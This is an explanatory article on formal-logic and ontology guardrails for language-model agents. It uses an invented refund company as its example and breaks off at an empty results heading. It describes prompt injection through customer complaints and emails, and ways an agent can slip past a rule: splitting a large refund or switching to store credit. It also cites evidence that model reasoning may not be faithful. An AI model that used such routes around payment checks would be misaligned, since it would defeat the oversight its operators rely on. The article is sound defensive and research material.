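# Formal Logic and Ontologies as Guardrails for Multi-Agent Systems

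## Agents, guardrails, logic and ontologies

A guardrail for an AI agent is a mechanism outside the agent's reasoning that restricts or checks what the agent does. Some guardrails use a second trained model to judge whether an action looks acceptable. Others use formal logic, where people write rules in a language with an exact meaning and a program checks whether an action complies. These rules need terms, such as "refund" and "approval", which can come from an ontology. An ontology is a machine-readable definition of the kinds of thing in a domain, their relations and the constraints on them. Researchers have long used both logic and ontologies to study multi-agent systems, in which several autonomous programs act in a shared environment and affect one another.

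*Logic-based technologies for multi-agent systems* (Calegari, Ciatto and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent as software that controls its own execution and has a criterion, such as a task or a goal, that guides it. The agents in a multi-agent system may communicate, coordinate, compete or cooperate. They don't need a language model for any of this, and for most of the field's history they didn't have one.

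A language-model agent is a large language model that chooses and calls software tools to carry out a task. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* reserves the word "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own steps, and uses "workflows" for those in which programmers set the sequence in code. Each request to run an outside function is a tool call. In the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, every tool has a name and a schema that lists the arguments it expects, so a call consists of a name and some values, such as "pay refund, request 17, $800". The result is added to the text that the model reads before it chooses its next step. Text about paying a customer moves no money until the surrounding software runs the payment function, so the tool call is a good place for a check.

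The running example is an invented company that handles refunds with three language-model agents. The reader agent turns customers' messages into refund requests, the approver agent decides on them, and the payer agent calls the payment tool. The company's only rule is that a refund over $500 needs prior approval. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule of the same form with a $50 threshold, and points out that either an attack or an honest mistake can break it. A customer might hide an instruction to the payer in a complaint, or the payer might mistake "looks fine to me" for an approval. If the payer sends an unapproved $800 refund, the company loses the same amount in both cases.

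### Classical agents and language-model agents

The idea of governing software by explicit rules is much older than language models. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) traces it to the expert systems of the 1980s, which separated a knowledge base of facts and if-then rules from the inference engine that reasoned over them. In the 1990s researchers brought logic programming to agents. The best-known design is the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, in which an agent holds beliefs about the world, desires it might pursue, and intentions it has committed to, usually in the form of plans. AgentSpeak(L), from 1996, was one of the first programming languages for such agents, and people still use its interpreter, Jason.

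A payer agent in this style would hold a belief that request 17 has approval, and a plan whose condition refers to that belief. If the agent paid wrongly, a programmer could open the list of beliefs, find the plan that matched, and see what went wrong. But the agent fails or has no answer in situations its rules don't cover, and somebody has to write all those rules by hand.

Ontologies entered the field as shared vocabularies. If two agents use the same ontology, each can tell what the other means by an expression, as Charles University's *Ontologies and Description Logic* explains. In *25 Years of Declarative Agent Technologies in Italy*, Ancona, Briola and colleagues (2026) count 107 papers on logic-based and related methods among the 453 papers at an Italian workshop on agents between 2000 and 2024. Of those 107, 29 concern ontologies and the semantic web (an effort to make web content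 machine-readable), and only 13 concern formal verification. The wider field also produced electronic institutions, rule-governed settings in which agents with different owners could deal with one another. The older line of work continues. For example, *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (2025) describes beliefs, desires and intentions in an ontology, so that a program can query an agent's mental state.

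A language-model agent stores its knowledge in billions of numerical weights, not in a list of beliefs that a developer can inspect. Bădică and colleagues stress that it lacks what they call a "Tell" service, a way to give the system a new fact that it will reliably retain. A developer can put the refund rule into the prompt, where it influences the current session, or retrain the model, which is expensive. Neither method makes the rule an entry that an inference engine must apply.

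Current models write out reasoning, called a "chain of thought", before they answer, but this text may not be a reliable substitute for the classical agent's beliefs. Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, two models from early 2025, and checked whether their written reasoning mentioned the hints. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* reports that it did in 25% of the cases where Claude used a hint and 39% of those where R1 did. Both models are now old, but later work reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) still gives grounds for caution. It includes evidence that a model may keep generating reasoning long after it has settled on its answer, although the reasoning tends to be more faithful where the model needs it to do the task.

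The written reasoning is still useful. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) argues that monitoring it for misbehaviour can work far better than monitoring actions and outputs alone. But it is uneven evidence about the agent, and a rule about payments has to refer to something more reliable. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes no assumptions about the model's reasoning. It treats the agent as an untrusted component that may attempt anything, and checks only the events the agent produces.

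In 2021 Calegari and colleagues expected logic-based methods to return because people can understand them. The more pressing reason for the recent guardrail papers is that language models now send email, edit files and move money. Bădică and colleagues worry that the newcomers will spend their effort on problems the older field has already addressed.

### Deduction from rules and facts

Deduction derives conclusions that must be true if the premises are true. Palumbo and colleagues write their rules in Datalog, a language from database research, and the refund rule fits their format in two lines:

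```
LargeRefund(a) :- RefundPayment(a), Amount(a, x), x > 500.
Deny(a)        :- LargeRefund(a), not HasApproval(a).
```

The sign ":-" means "if" and a comma means "and". Suppose the payer proposes a payment p1 of $800. The input facts are that p1 is a refund payment and that its amount is 800. From these, the first rule derives that p1 is a large refund. If the record holds no approval for p1, the second rule uses that fact to derive Deny(p1), and the payment stops.

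The rule engine starts from the facts and applies the rules until they produce no new facts. In Datalog, this process always ends if the set of facts is finite, and it gives one definite result. Palumbo and colleagues let a denial override a permission when rules conflict, and they use a default when no rule applies.

A satisfiability solver instead searches for values that make a set of conditions all true together, or establishes that no such values exist. Given the refund rule, the amount of $800, and the statements that there is no approval and that the payment complies, it will find that these cannot all be true. People often use "solver" loosely for both sorts of program.

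The two Datalog lines don't express that "prior" approval must come before the payment, or that "needs" is an obligation. Temporal logic is designed to handle time, and deontic logic to handle obligation. Errors in the inputs also lead to errors in the result. If someone enters a false approval, the program will derive the wrong verdict even though its deduction is valid.

### What the words in a rule refer to

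The company may have one tool that refunds a card, another that issues store credit and a third that reverses a charge. An ontology lets the company state once whether the $500 rule covers all of them. Without one, someone could write a separate rule for each tool, but would have to remember to add another whenever a new tool arrived.

An ontology's main parts are classes, relations and individuals. "Refund payment" is a class, and "card refund" and "store credit" can be subclasses of it. "Approves" is a relation between an approver and a payment. The payment p1 and the approver agent are individuals. Whatever holds for all members of a class also holds for members of its subclasses, so a rule about refund payments covers p1 if p1 is a card refund. Ontologies commonly use description logic, a family of languages less expressive than full first-order logic. Their limited expressiveness makes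 them decidable, meaning that a program can always determine whether a statement follows from the ontology.

Description logic divides an ontology into a TBox ("terminological") and an ABox ("assertional"). The TBox holds general definitions, such as "a card refund is a refund payment" and "a refund payment over $500 requires an approval". The ABox holds particular facts, such as "p1 is a card refund" and "the amount of p1 is $800". *SecureGARD* (Xiong, Wen et al., 2026) uses this division in a guardrail for language-model agents. The system translates each tool call into a class of action, looks up the conditions for that class in the TBox, and compares them with the verified facts about the current run in the ABox. The TBox stays fixed while the agents work and only the facts change, so an agent cannot rewrite the definition of a refund during a task.

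### One missing fact

Suppose again that the payer proposes to pay $800, and that the record contains nothing about an approval. What can be concluded depends on how the logic treats missing information.

Datalog uses closed-world reasoning, in which anything the program cannot derive counts as false. If no approval is on record, approval counts as false and the request is denied.

Under open-world reasoning, a missing fact is unknown, not false. An approval may exist outside the record, so the program can derive neither that p1 has approval nor that it lacks one. A rule that blocks payments *known* to lack approval therefore does not apply, and if the default is to allow, the $800 goes out. Similarly, a satisfiability solver with no fact about approval in its input can return a solution in which approval was given. Description logic uses open-world reasoning as standard. This suits a vocabulary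 for combining information from many incomplete sources, but it can let unapproved payments through if someone uses it for payment control without accounting for missing facts.

The simplest repair is to reverse the rule, so that a large payment goes through only if the program can derive an approval. The missing fact then stops the payment on either reading. Another repair is to treat "unknown" as a separate value, as Shan, Zhang and Liu (2026) do in *Ontology-Governed Epistemic Authorization in Heterogeneous LLM Multi-Agent Systems*. Their gate fills in the unknown fields in every possible way, applies the policy to each resulting version of the record, and authorises an action only if every version leads to it. For the $800 refund, "approved" leads to payment and "not approved" leads to a block, so the gate abstains. For a $200 refund with the same gap, both versions lead to payment, so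 the gate allows it. The method is sound as long as the true state is among the versions considered, so it fails when the record lists a false approval as known.

Xiong and colleagues get a similar effect with three verdicts. An action is "forbidden" if it exceeds what the user's request and the tools' permissions allow, "waiting" if it lacks a required fact that the agent could still obtain, and "ready" if nothing is missing. The $800 payment would be waiting, and the system could look for an approval.

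The closed-world reading is correct as well as safe if the refund company records every approval in one log, because a missing entry then means that no one approved the refund. But it will block legitimate payments if managers also approve refunds by telephone without logging them.

### From proposal to verdict

Most of the systems in this field share a loop. In the refund example it runs as follows:

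1. The payer agent proposes a tool call: pay $800 on request 17.
2. Software between the agent and the tool holds the call and turns it into facts, adding what the company's records contain about the request.
3. A program checks the facts against the rules.
4. The software runs the call, blocks it, or refers it to a person.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, adds that some guardrails rewrite the action, for instance by substituting a permitted one. The check has to come before the action, because an action such as a payment may not be reversible. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, check every tool call an agent proposes before it runs. Their check is fail-closed, meaning that the call is refused if the check cannot reach a proper verdict. An agent whose action is blocked can be told why and try something else, such as asking the approver. The Model Context Protocol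 recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a tool call.

With several agents, the second step is harder than it looks. Suppose a customer's email contains the words "this refund is already approved", and the reader agent copies them into its note to the payer. If the software takes its facts from the agents' messages, it will record an approval that never happened. Using the approver agent's own logged decisions instead prevents this error. The check also has to cover the agents' combined actions. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes two agents that share a budget of $100,000. If one spends $45,000 and the other $60,000, each is within the budget as far as it can tell, but together they exceed it by $5,000. Sterling's remedy is to let the agents only propose actions and leave the decision to a component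 with access to the whole state.

The guardrail in this loop can be symbolic, neural or neuro-symbolic. A symbolic guardrail applies explicit rules through deduction or deterministic code. A neural guardrail relies on the judgment of a trained model, most often a language model. A neuro-symbolic guardrail combines a trained model with explicit rules or a logic solver, for example by using a language model to translate a written policy into logic. Hong and colleagues classify many of these combinations as neural, because a check that a language model writes or carries out can fail in the ways language models do.

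Which type a company can use depends partly on the rule. The amount of a refund is a number in the tool call, and an approval is an entry in a log, so deterministic code can check both. It cannot check whether a customer's complaint is genuine. Ray makes the same distinction with an email and payments assistant. A guardrail can enforce a daily cap on transfers exactly by keeping a running total for each recipient. To enforce a ban on emailing personal data to unapproved recipients, it has to determine whether a text contains personal data. Only a fallible judge can assess that, so the designer has to trade missed violations against false alarms.

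## Writing rules for agents in formal logic

The refund company's Datalog rule leaves out two words of its policy, "needs" and "prior". Logicians have built separate languages for duties, time, chains of relations and arithmetic. The refund rule is written differently in each, and writing it out tends to expose questions that the English sentence leaves open.

### Obligations, permissions and prohibitions

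Deontic logic extends ordinary logic with operators for duties. O p means that p is obligatory, P p that p is permissible, and F p that p is impermissible. Only one of the three has to be basic. The usual scheme starts with O and defines p as permissible if its opposite is not obligatory (P p = ¬O¬p, where ¬ means "not"), and impermissible if its opposite is obligatory (F p = O¬p). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) traces this scheme back to Ockham and Leibniz.

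F(payment | large refund, no approval), where the bar means "given", expresses the company's refund rule. It forbids the payer from paying a large refund without approval and leaves the approver free to refuse. O(approval | large refund request) would be wrong because it would require the approver to approve every large request.

Standard deontic logic, the most studied system, explains the operators through possible worlds, which are ways things could go. Some of these worlds are acceptable, and O p holds if p is true in all of the acceptable ones. The actual world may not be acceptable, so O p can hold while p is false, which is how the logic represents a broken rule. If p is obligatory, and it is also obligatory that p implies q, then q is obligatory. Duties also never conflict in this logic. O p rules out O¬p because at least one world is acceptable, and p cannot be both true and false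 there.

Since permission here means only the absence of a prohibition, any tool call that no rule mentions is permitted, which is a bad default for a company that has just given its payer a new payment tool. In *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026) instead describe a system that denies any action not explicitly permitted. Their language can also attach a duty to a permission. For example, an agent may install software but must then notify the head of information security. A separate statement, called a dispensation, can waive the duty. Rego and Cedar, two policy languages in production use, have no construct for such duties, so a programmer has to write a separate rule that checks for the notification.

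These are all regulative norms, which state what an agent must, may or must not do. Constitutive norms define what counts as what. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) gives the example that leaving a store with an unpaid item counts as stealing it, provided that the person is not the store's manager. The refund company needs such norms before its rule can apply to anything. It could state that only an entry by the approver agent in the approval log counts as approval, so a chat message reading "looks fine to me" does not. It could also state that all payments on one order count as a single refund. Otherwise the payer could send $800 as two payments of $400 without making a refund over $500.

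### Chisholm's puzzle

Suppose the company also wants accurate records, and adds two instructions about marking payments as approved. The payer then skips the approval. The situation is:

1. The payer ought to get approval.
2. It ought to be that, if the payer gets approval, it marks the payment "approved".
3. If the payer doesn't get approval, it ought not to mark the payment "approved".
4. The payer doesn't get approval.

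This has the same structure as a puzzle the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963, in which Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. He ought to tell them he is coming if he goes, and ought not to tell them if he doesn't. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) has a version about a manager who ought to review a budget and submit it for approval. In each version, the four sentences seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. Sentence 3 is a contrary-to-duty obligation, meaning a duty that arises when someone has failed to fulfil another. Company policies contain many of these, because people need to know what to do after a mistake.

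With a for "the payer gets approval", m for "the payer marks the payment approved" and → for "if … then", the most direct translation is:

```
1.  O a
2.  O (a → m)
3.  ¬a → O ¬m
4.  ¬a
```

Lines 1 and 2 imply O m, so the payer ought to mark the payment approved. Lines 3 and 4 imply O ¬m, so it ought not to. Standard deontic logic excludes conflicting duties, so the set is inconsistent.

The two conditional instructions look alike in English, but the formulas put the O in different places. The company meant each instruction to add something, but putting the O in the same place in both makes one of them redundant. If line 3 becomes O(¬a → ¬m), it follows from line 1, because the payer gets approval in every acceptable world and the condition "if it doesn't" never applies there. If line 2 becomes a → O m, it follows from line 4, because in this logic an "if" statement with a false condition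 is true.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* concludes that something must be wrong with the formalisation, the logic or our intuitions. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a guardrail's checker could derive that every payment is obligatory. The checker would also fail exactly when an agent had broken a rule and the company needed to know what to do next.

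Much of the later debate is about when a conditional duty becomes an actual one. Under "factual detachment", this happens when the duty's condition is true, and under "deontic detachment", when its condition is obligatory. Accepting both without restriction brings back the contradiction about marking the payment. One influential approach ranks worlds from better to worse and takes sentence 3 to describe the best of the worlds in which the payer has no approval. That removes the contradiction, but it never yields an actual duty to leave the payment unmarked, because the best worlds overall are still those in which the payer got approval. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) makes the same criticism of such preference-based logics, which it says handle contrary-to-duty obligations elegantly but struggle with factual detachment.

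Unrestricted factual detachment can also produce unwanted duties. Suppose a rule requires any unapproved refund that the payer sends to come from the reserve account. If a checker applies this rule as soon as it predicts an unapproved refund, it derives a duty to send the refund from the reserve account, and hence a duty to send it. (The philosopher's version, from 1984, concerns a man who ought to kill his mother gently if he kills her at all.) A common repair is to detach the duty only once its condition is settled. Guardrails have a fairly natural test for this, because a payment in the log has already happened, while a proposed payment can still be blocked.

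### Defeasible rules with priorities

*Governing Governance* (2017) describes three types of rule in defeasible logic. A strict rule always establishes its conclusion when its condition holds. A defeasible rule does so unless another rule defeats it. A defeater only blocks contrary conclusions and never establishes one. To test a conclusion, the program searches for counterarguments and then for replies to them. Rule writers can also assign priorities to conflicting rules.

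Here is the refund version of Chisholm's puzzle in that style, with ⇒ for a defeasible rule and > for "takes priority over":

```
r1:  large refund  ⇒  O a
r2:  O a           ⇒  O m
r3:  ¬a            ⇒  O ¬m
r3 > r2
```

Given a large refund without approval, r1 yields the duty to get approval. Rules r2 and r3 then conflict about marking the payment, and r3 prevails because it has priority. The program concludes that the payer has breached its duty to get approval and ought not to mark the payment approved, which is the sensible answer. If the author had forgotten to set that priority, the program would have drawn no conclusion about marking. That gap would be a much smaller failure than a contradiction, from which everything follows.

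The same mechanism separates an exception from a violation. Suppose refunds that a court has ordered need no approval:

```
r4:  court order  ⇒  P ¬a
r4 > r1
```

For a court-ordered refund, r4 defeats r1, so the payer has no duty to get approval and breaks no rule by paying without it. Rule r3 still applies, and the payer ought not to mark the payment approved. In Chisholm's case, by contrast, the original duty still holds and the payer has violated it.

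This difference matters for rules about compensation. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argues that a duty to compensate should depend on a violation, not merely on something not happening. If the company wrote "if there is no approval, recover the money", the rule would also reverse court-ordered refunds. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026), which encodes laws for robots in defeasible deontic logic, uses the operator ⊗ for compensation. "Approval ⊗ recovery" means that approval is obligatory and that, if the payer violates that duty, recovering the money becomes obligatory. Governatori treats a compensated violation as legal, though less ideal than compliance.

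*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2025) uses answer set programming, a relative of Datalog that can produce several possible worlds. It treats an obligation as a constraint that discards any world in which the duty goes unmet. This answers an old doubt about whether norms can have a logic, given that they are neither true nor false, since a constraint needn't be true or false either. But Governatori stresses that people can break a norm without making the system inconsistent. A constraint that discards every non-compliant world is suitable for checking a proposed payment, but for a payment that has already gone out, the program has to switch that constraint off. Gupta and colleagues' method does let a program include and exclude norms.

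According to *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), a program can compute all the conclusions of a rule set in defeasible deontic logic in time proportional to the size of the set. But the people who write the rules have to find the conflicts between them and decide which rule should take precedence.

### Order and time

None of the rules so far captures "prior". Temporal logic describes sequences of events, with operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". Many versions add operators for the past, including "once", which means "at some earlier point, or now". The refund rule becomes:

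```
always ( LargePayment → once Approved )
```

The formula holds if the log contains a request, an approval and a payment, in that order. If the approval comes after the payment, the formula is false at the payment. An auditor who checked only that the log contained an approval would miss the violation.

Because an agent's session ends, recent work generally uses a version of temporal logic for finite traces. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) applies this logic to a similar refund policy. A program can turn each formula into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that reads one event at a time. For the formula above, three states are enough: "no approval yet", "approved" and "violated". The amount of a refund is not a true-or-false proposition, so separate code compares it with the limit and passes the result to the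 automaton. In the paper's example, the limit is $42, the agent proposes $50, and the check fails before the refund goes out. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports that temporal logic dominates the work on specifying safety rules for language-model agents.

The formula has an obvious hole, however. It doesn't connect the approval to the payment, so a single approval on Monday morning would cover every large refund for the rest of the session. Metric first-order temporal logic fixes this with variables that range over data and with bounds on time:

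```
always, for every order o and amount x:
  ( Refund(o, x) and x > 500 )  →  once in the last 24 hours Approved(o)
```

If a manager approves order 17 at 10:00 on Monday, a refund on that order complies at 09:00 on Tuesday but not at 11:00. An approval for order 16 doesn't authorize a refund on order 17. The rule still allows a $5,000 refund after an approval for $600, unless its author ties the approval to the amount by writing Approved(o, x). It also allows two refunds on one approval, which the author can prevent by requiring that no other refund on the order has taken place since the approval.

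*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) applied rules of this form to recorded runs from existing security benchmarks. In one run, the agent searched a database, read a record, asked for confirmation and then deleted the record. The rule "a destructive action needs an earlier approval" raised no alarm because the log showed an approval one step before the deletion. But the recordings rarely included approvals and never included times, so the general rules did little more than detect risky types of action, which a list of keywords could have done. A more expressive language is useful only if the log contains what its formulas refer to.

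Governatori has a deeper objection to temporal logic as a language for norms. He imagines a privacy act that forbids collecting personal information without a court order, although destroying the information unread makes up for a breach. The act also forbids collecting medical information, except by those who may collect personal information. An organisation with no court order collects both, then destroys the personal information. That makes up for the first breach, but collecting the medical information is a second breach, because the organisation never had permission to collect personal information. In temporal logic, "collecting personal information is permissible" can be written as "collecting personal information eventually happens", which the illegal collection makes true. All the formulas for the act then hold, and a checker would report that the organisation had complied.

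The mistake is to use a statement about what happens in place of a statement about what is permissible. The refund rule avoids this mistake because it only restricts the order of events, so temporal logic suits it well. A policy in which one permission depends on another needs deontic operators, or a log that records permissions as separate facts.

### Datalog and chains of relations

Suppose managers can delegate the power to approve refunds, and the people they choose can delegate it further. Datalog expresses this with a recursive rule, in which the same relation appears on both sides:

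```
MayApprove(x) :- Manager(x).
MayApprove(y) :- MayApprove(x), Delegates(x, y).
```

If Ada is a manager, Ada delegates to Ben, and Ben delegates to the approver agent, the program derives that Ada may approve refunds, then Ben, then the approver agent. The next pass adds nothing, so the program stops. The same two lines work for a chain of any length, whereas a language without recursion would need a separate rule for each length. Palumbo and colleagues use recursion to trace influence. If an email depends on a message that depends on an untrusted document, their rules mark the email as tainted too.

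Basic Datalog rules always finish running because they only combine names that already occur in the facts, and a finite number of names allows only a finite number of conclusions. Arithmetic can break this guarantee because it can create new values. For example, a rule that derives payment number n + 1 from every payment number n would run forever.

Negation needs similar care, because the program must finish deriving approvals before it can conclude "not approved". Suppose a refund is approved if it is not suspicious, and suspicious if it is not approved. With no other facts, "approved" and "suspicious" are equally good answers. To ensure a single verdict, Palumbo and colleagues use stratified negation, which excludes such circular rules by arranging rules in layers and completing each layer before the next one negates anything in it.

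Datalog has no temporal operators. A rule writer can store times as data and compare them, which is enough for a condition such as "approved within the last 24 hours". But rules of this type can only require that something has already happened. They cannot require a follow-up action, as Xiao and colleagues point out about Palumbo and colleagues' policies.

### Constraint solving over numbers

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) extends a satisfiability solver with theories of particular domains, above all arithmetic. Suppose the company has already refunded $350 on an order without approval, and the payer proposes a further x dollars:

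```
x + 350 > 500  →  approved
approved = false
x = 200
```

No assignment satisfies all three lines, so the payment breaks the rule. If the payer removes the last line and asks for the largest possible x, a solver that supports optimisation will return 150, which is the most the payer can send without approval.

A solver can assume an approval that no one has recorded, so the program should check whether a payment can violate the rule, not whether it can comply. When the approval status is unknown, a further $200 could violate the rule, but a further $100 could not.

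Before any agent runs, SMT can also find rules that can't all be followed together. For example, if the company promises to refund recalled products within an hour but its approver takes at least two hours, a solver can show that the promise conflicts with the approval rule for any recalled product over $500. Xiao and colleagues use the Z3 solver to run similar numerical checks on their own rules.

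The solver can in principle always reach a verdict on linear arithmetic, where conditions only add unknowns or multiply them by constants. If conditions multiply unknown whole numbers together, no method can settle every case, and the solver may return "unknown". Even a solvable query can take too long for a customer who is waiting. If the solver returns "unknown" or takes too long, a guardrail has to treat the result as a refusal or pass the case to a person.

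### Comparing the languages

"By hand" means the author has to write each exception into the condition of the rule it limits.

| Language | Exceptions | History | Data | Numbers | Is a verdict always reached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deontic logic | Poor; see Chisholm's puzzle | No | No | No | Yes, but it may rest on a contradiction |
| Defeasible deontic logic | Yes, through priorities | Only in temporal extensions | Limited in the basic version | No | Yes, though an unresolved conflict yields no conclusion |
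| Finite-trace temporal logic | By hand | Yes, order of events | No | Only through separate tests | Yes at the end of a run; some rules stay pending until then |
| Metric first-order temporal logic | By hand | Yes, with time limits | Yes | Comparisons and time limits | Yes for past-looking rules in the fragment that monitors accept |
| Datalog | Through "not" | If the log supplies past events as facts | Yes, including chains of any length | Comparisons | Yes, if no rule creates new values |
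| SMT | By hand | If the query includes the log | Yes | Yes, its main strength | For linear arithmetic; otherwise perhaps "unknown" |

Datalog or metric temporal logic would be enough for the refund rule alone. A company with many exceptions and remedies gains more from defeasible rules, and one with budgets and running totals gains more from SMT. In practice designers mix these languages. Xiao and colleagues, for example, pair temporal formulas with numerical tests. Other logics describe what a group of agents can bring about, and people use them mainly to analyse a system in advance. Whichever language the company picks, someone still has to translate its written policy correctly.

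### What a monitor can enforce by blocking

"No large refund without prior approval" is a safety property, informally a requirement that nothing bad ever happens. More precisely, if a run violates a safety property, the violation becomes permanent at some definite point in the run. Once an unapproved $800 refund has gone out, no later event can make that run comply.

"Every refund is eventually followed by a confirmation to the customer" is a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens. No finite sequence of events can prove a violation, because the agent might still send the confirmation next, however long the customer has waited. Xiao and colleagues classify such a rule as pending after each refund until the confirmation arrives.

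Fred Schneider showed in 2000 that a monitor that can only watch a run and halt it can enforce only safety properties. The monitor must decide from the events so far. Halting a run rejects every possible continuation, so the monitor should halt only when all of them are bad. It accepts any run it never halts, so the runs it rejects are exactly those with a bad beginning, which is what defines a safety property.

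The monitor never finds such a beginning for the confirmation rule, because a later message could still satisfy the rule. Halting the agent would be self-defeating, because the agent could then no longer send the confirmation.

A system can do better if it can do more than block actions. Xiao and colleagues' monitor reminds the agent of any pending duty at the end of the session and records a failure if the agent still doesn't act. Joshi and colleagues give each duty a deadline and alert someone if the agent misses it. These measures make compliance more likely but don't guarantee it. If the confirmation is a fixed message, the surrounding software could send it without involving the agent. This comes closer to a guarantee but still depends on the email service.

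A deadline such as "Send a confirmation within 24 hours" is technically a safety property, because the violation is permanent once the time has passed. But as with liveness properties, a monitor that only blocks actions cannot enforce it, because it cannot stop time from passing. Such a monitor can enforce a safety property only if it can prevent the event that would complete the violation.

The company can sometimes redesign the rule around an event that the monitor controls. For example, it could hold each new refund until the payer has confirmed the previous one. This rule is a safety property, so the monitor can enforce it by blocking refunds, but the last customer of the day might still never receive a confirmation.

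## Ontologies: defining what the rules refer to

A rule about refunds covers only what the checker counts as a refund. The payer has tools to refund a card, issue store credit or accept a chargeback, which means not contesting a payment reversal by the customer's bank. All three cost the company money. If the checker counts only card refunds, the payer can issue $800 of store credit without approval, and the log will show no violation.

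This can happen without an attacker. After the guardrail blocks a card refund, an agent trying to satisfy the customer may well offer store credit instead.

### One rule for three tools

The company can fix this with a very small ontology, in which ⊑ means "is a subclass of":

```
CardRefund          ⊑ Payout
StoreCredit         ⊑ Payout
AcceptedChargeback  ⊑ Payout
```

It also needs a table that links each tool to a class and shows where to find the amount:

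| Tool | Class | Amount in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| `refund_card(order, cents)` | CardRefund | `cents` divided by 100 |
| `grant_credit(customer, value)` | StoreCredit | `value` |
| `accept_dispute(case)` | AcceptedChargeback | From the bank's case record |

The rule then refers only to the parent class:

```
Deny(a) :- Payout(a), Amount(a, x), x > 500, not HasApproval(a).
```

Suppose the payer calls `accept_dispute` on case 91, and the bank's record gives the amount as $800. The software labels the call a7 and records AcceptedChargeback(a7) and Amount(a7, 800). The subclass statement yields Payout(a7). There is no approval on record, so the rule yields Deny(a7), even though it doesn't refer to chargebacks or any particular tool. If the company later adds a gift-card tool, it will need to add a subclass statement and a row in the table, but it won't need to change the rule.

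The third column matters too. A checker that compared `cents` directly with 500 would demand approval for a $6 refund.

Writing even this much forces decisions that the English policy left open. An accountant might object that store credit isn't a payout, because no cash leaves the bank. Someone has to settle that, and the subclass statement records the decision where others can find and challenge it. But the rules now also depend on the table classifying each tool correctly. If a developer files `grant_credit` under "account update", no rule about payouts will apply to it. Refusing unclassified tools is a sensible default, but it doesn't catch misclassified ones.

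It is tempting to put the approval requirement into the ontology as well:

```
LargePayout ⊑ ∃hasApproval.Approval
```

This means that every large payout has some approval. Given an $800 payout with no approval on record, a description logic reasoner will infer that an unrecorded approval exists rather than report a problem, because it uses open-world reasoning. The ontology should therefore define the classes, and a closed-world rule like the Datalog one should check for the approval.

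### From tool call to verdict in SecureGARD

SecureGARD applies the same idea to general-purpose agents that handle email, files and bank accounts. Its first step, grounding, turns a tool call into a description with four parts: the class of action, its effects, the role each argument plays (such as recipient or amount), and the context. The context includes where each argument's value came from and which facts the system has already verified.

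The ontology connects classes of action to states of the world through four relations. For the refund company they might look like this:

```
requires    (LargePayout,    Approved)
establishes (ApproveRefund,  Approved)
invalidates (LargePayout,    Approved)
observes    (LookUpApproval, Approved)
```

A large payout requires an approval. The approver's decision establishes one, and checking the approval log can reveal an existing one. The "invalidates" line means that a payout uses up its approval, so two refunds cannot be sent on one approval. LargePayout must be its own class because the relations cannot express a condition such as "over $500". Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that their vocabulary lacks conditional and temporal dependencies, so it also cannot express an approval that expires after 24 hours.

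SecureGARD first checks whether an action stays within the agent's authority and marks it forbidden if it does not. One fixed axiom forbids any action that changes something unless the action serves the user's original goal or an accepted change of plan. If the action passes, the system checks whether it has verified every required state. The action is ready if it has, and waiting otherwise.

While an unapproved $800 payment is waiting, the payer can propose a log lookup, which has to pass the same checks. If the lookup finds an approval, SecureGARD adds that fact to the ABox and judges the payment again. This time it is ready. After each successful action, the update is:

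```
new ABox = (old ABox − invalidated states) + established states + observed states
```

Only successful actions and structured tool results can add facts to the ABox, so the agent's claims and free text have no effect on it. Xiong and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an agent to send a payroll file to Dora. An injected email supplies the attacker's address, with a claim that someone has already verified it. SecureGARD ignores the claim and holds the message until a contacts lookup returns Dora's real address. The two addresses differ, so the verdict becomes "forbidden".

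If the grounding step assigns a call to the wrong class, the system will apply the wrong requirements without any sign of an error. Xiong and colleagues report no separate error rate for this step.

### Revising the ontology between runs

The people who write an ontology will miss some dependencies. SecureGARD looks for these missing dependencies in recorded training runs, while no agents are running. It discards failures caused by bad planning, broken tools or unreliable data, then gives summaries of the rest to the language model GPT-4o, which proposes new statements. The new statements can use only the four relations and a fixed vocabulary.

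One such statement is that sending an email requires a verified recipient. To support it, the training runs must include independent tasks in which the email had to wait while the recipient was unverified, and others in which it was ready to send once the recipient was verified. The order of events alone doesn't count as evidence. A program then checks that the proposed change fixes the failures that prompted it, creates no contradiction, preserves a set of protected conclusions and agrees with held-out data. If several changes pass, the system picks the smallest.

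This procedure added 24 statements to the ontology, all from training runs on AgentDojo. In this benchmark, attackers hide instructions in the data that agents read while doing office, banking, Slack and travel tasks. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench (ASB), the additions cut the share of successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini from 4.3% to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 36.5% to 34.8%. The procedure can't add new classes because the vocabulary is fixed, so a person would still have to add one such as "gift card".

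### SecureGARD's test results

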